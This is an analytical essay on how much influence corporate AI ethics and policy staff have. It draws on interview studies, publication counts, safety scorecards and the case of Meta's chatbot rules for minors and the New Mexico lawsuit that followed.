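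Coworkers were usually friendly to the ethics staff, but the staff had to persuade the product managers, who controlled the time and money, and had no authority to insist. Ali and colleagues call these staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because so much depended on personal diplomacy. One staff member rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and approached product teams with the idea, "I'm here to help you make a better product." This approach works well when the safer product is also the better one, but it is less useful when the right advice is to drop the feature, as several interviewees thought it sometimes was.

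The first obstacle was launch dates, because teams often asked for a review after they had trained the model, when a serious change would mean missing the deadline. A former ethics worker said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team getting in the way". A director outside the ethics team said he had never needed to consult the fairness staff, because his company was well managed and such problems rarely arose. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias.

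Measurement was another problem. Companies judged teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users. An intern had to show that ignoring a harm would lose the company more money than slowing the product down, and never saw anyone prove it. When ethics staff introduced tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether the target was 80% or 85%, and often nobody could say. This supports the view that test results help an institute only if someone has decided in advance what counts as a failure.

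Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships staff relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months. People who objected loudly also felt they were risking their careers, and several mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning. One man left his company because he expected to have to stop a launch and to have no protection if he did.

Ali and colleagues' sample is small, and people with a grievance may have been more eager to talk. But another survey they cite found a similar problem outside the ethics teams. In that survey, 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

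Conditions have improved since then, according to staff. Deng and colleagues' review, published in August 2026, covers research from 2019 to August 2025. In the early studies, fairness testing was usually one determined employee's project, and one group of practitioners was told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for bias. Studies since 2023 describe specialist jobs, regular tests and documentation that counts towards some employees' performance targets.

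The best evidence of a change over time is a study by Vaast (2025), one of those in the review. Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought AI ethics had become a more important issue between the interviews. Interviewing the same people twice avoids a weakness of most comparisons, which use different groups several years apart.

Still, giving an issue more importance doesn't necessarily make a product safer. Deng and colleagues found that staff often lacked the training and organisational support they needed. In finance, hiring and health care, companies sometimes formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone who knew how to do it. Only two of the 161 papers reviewed used controlled experiments and three observed people at work, so nearly all the evidence consists of what staff told researchers. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft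 Research, so they are well placed to study the subject but also have a stake in it, though their findings on company support are unflattering.

### What companies publish

Counting papers avoids the problem of relying on interviews. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed et al., 2024) compares how much AI companies contribute to research on responsible AI and to mainstream AI research. Leading companies published little on responsible AI for their size, and their patents rarely drew on that research. Patents are an imperfect guide to products, however, because they don't show when a company decides not to sell something or when a reviewer removes a feature.

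*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 67 corporate papers (4%) dealt with high-risk areas once a system was in use, compared with 217 academic papers (6%). Only six corporate and 16 academic papers addressed behavioural topics, and none covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. Companies may study these risks privately, since they hold the conversation data, but others can't use findings that aren't published.

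Companies may also publish principles for a commercial reason, to attract staff. In *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, Ahmed and Jia (2024) collected the responsible AI principles of more than 8,700 firms and compared them with data that included job advertisements and academic publications. They argue that AI scientists care about responsible practices, so companies competing to hire them feel compelled to make such commitments. The commitments could lead to real change if the scientists stay interested after they join, but they could equally do no more than help with recruitment.

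### Two sets of scores

Two larger studies compare what companies do with what they promised or ought to do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. In the *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts grade nine companies from A to F, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026.

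| Company | White House score | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C | C |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ | B |
| Google (DeepMind in the Index) | 76.7% | C | C− |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | D− | D− |

Neither exercise covered Tencent, SenseTime, Megvii or Naver. The average White House score was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

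The most relevant White House indicator is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. To get the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and the start-up Inflection did so. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI, which had the highest total, couldn't point to a public document showing that their safety staff had the means to do their jobs, even though all of them had promised the government that they would empower these teams.

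Under Wang and colleagues' method, a company can raise its score by publishing documents. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, and those it missed included reporting its models' limitations and reporting their appropriate uses. Publishing suitable documents on these two subjects would have raised its score from 83.3% to 90% without any change to ChatGPT. In-house policy institutes are good at producing documents, so a company with a busy institute may score well for that reason alone. A company that protects its models very well but sensibly keeps the details secret may score too low. There are also no comparable scores from before 2023, so the scores can't be used to tell whether a company changed anything after signing.

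The *AI Safety Index* relies less on companies' own descriptions and includes outside tests of models, harmful incidents, lawsuits and military work. Its experts can and did give poor grades to well-written policies. They graded no company above D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this retreat as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

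The grades depend heavily on who gives them, though. Each expert chose how to weigh each piece of evidence, and the individual grades are confidential. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A reader who thinks existential risk is remote might reasonably rank the companies differently. The evidence also predates Google's long safety report on Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's three levels of access for security professionals.

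Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all employ policy researchers and rank highest in the table, but they are also the companies that journalists and governments watch most closely, so their ranking is weak evidence that policy institutes make companies safer. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Size, money and scrutiny could explain most of that gap.

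### Meta's chatbot rules

Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations. They said they gave such credit even when a company's other behaviour contradicted it. Eight months after the period their evidence covered, Reuters revealed Meta's instructions for how its chatbots should treat children.

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long and set out for staff and contractors what chatbots could say. It allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules (Reuters, carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual'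 chats with kids, report shows*).

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that the company had removed them. He admitted that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them, and it declined to provide the revised rules. A letter from Senator Markey's office called the inclusion of the passages "inexplicable".

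Three departments and an ethicist approved the passages, either because they failed to notice a mistake or because they agreed to them, and in both cases their approval gave children no protection. A reviewer who signs off 200 pages of examples may well not have read each one carefully. Approval can even do harm by leading engineers to believe that someone else has thought about the ethics.

Later documents show, however, that some of Meta's policy staff had objected to parts of its plans. In January 2026 a New Mexico court made public internal messages that the state had obtained for a lawsuit about child safety. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that in January 2024 the head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote that letting adults create romantic characters under 18 was neither advisable nor defensible. Meta's global head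 of safety agreed. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global policy, thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise and predicted a backlash. In March 2024 an employee wrote that the staff had "pushed hard for parental controls", but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

Stone said the state had chosen its documents selectively, and he had a point. None of the messages was by Zuckerberg. According to one, he wanted to keep explicit conversations from at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from having romantic exchanges with under-18 characters. The policy staff seem to have got the rule they wanted against such exchanges, but the Wall Street Journal still found sexualised underage characters on Meta's services in April 2025. Reuters had also reported, as quoted by Common Dreams, that Zuckerberg scolded managers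 for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring.

Meta promised parental controls in October 2025, about 19 months after the message saying that the staff had lost that argument. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, announced that parents would be able to switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. On 23 January 2026, the company updated that post to say it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version. Fortune (2026) noted that the update came days before the New Mexico trial. The policy staff had been right about the controls and the backlash, but press reports and the coming trial explain the timing much better than the staff's advice does.

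A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March. On 6 August a judge added $567 million and ordered restrictions on its AI chatbots and limits on how long children could use its platforms (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Most of the case concerned social media rather than chatbots. The new measures apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal. Even so, a court can now check whether Meta carries out the measures, whereas its own policy staff could not make it do so.

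### Quiet influence and publicised success

Without the lawsuit, nobody outside Meta would have seen Sinha's objection or the apparent concession on under-18 characters. Advice that works usually leaves even less trace. If a researcher mentions a danger over lunch and an engineer drops the idea, there is no product to examine. Because such cases are missing from the record, in-house staff look less influential than they are. This underestimate is probably greatest for people who get involved before anyone has written a plan.

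Confidentiality agreements hide more of the record. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined an interview because of such agreements or on the advice of company lawyers. The agreements cover successes as well as failures, so it isn't obvious which way they bias the interviews. Lawsuits and leaks, by contrast, make the staff seem less influential than they are, because lawyers and angry employees look for failures.

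Company publicity has the opposite effect, because readers see the reviews that improved a product and seldom hear of the advice that managers ignored.

Some made-up figures show how far these biases can move an estimate. Suppose an institute advises on 50 products and changes 20 of them, a success rate of 40%. The company publicises four successes, and journalists discover two failures. Outsiders then see four successes in six cases, or 67%. If a court later releases the records of ten more failures, the visible rate falls to four in sixteen, or 25%, although the actual rate is still 40%.

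Some influence may go unreported, so a lack of public evidence about any single company should be interpreted cautiously, but this can't explain every case. When a company advertises its other good works but reports no influence of this kind for years, that suggests there isn't much to report. The exception is when a company stops a harmful product, because it can't take credit without admitting that it considered making the product. SenseTime, for example, would gain little from announcing that its committee had rejected a camera that searched for people by ethnicity, even if that were the committee's best decision.
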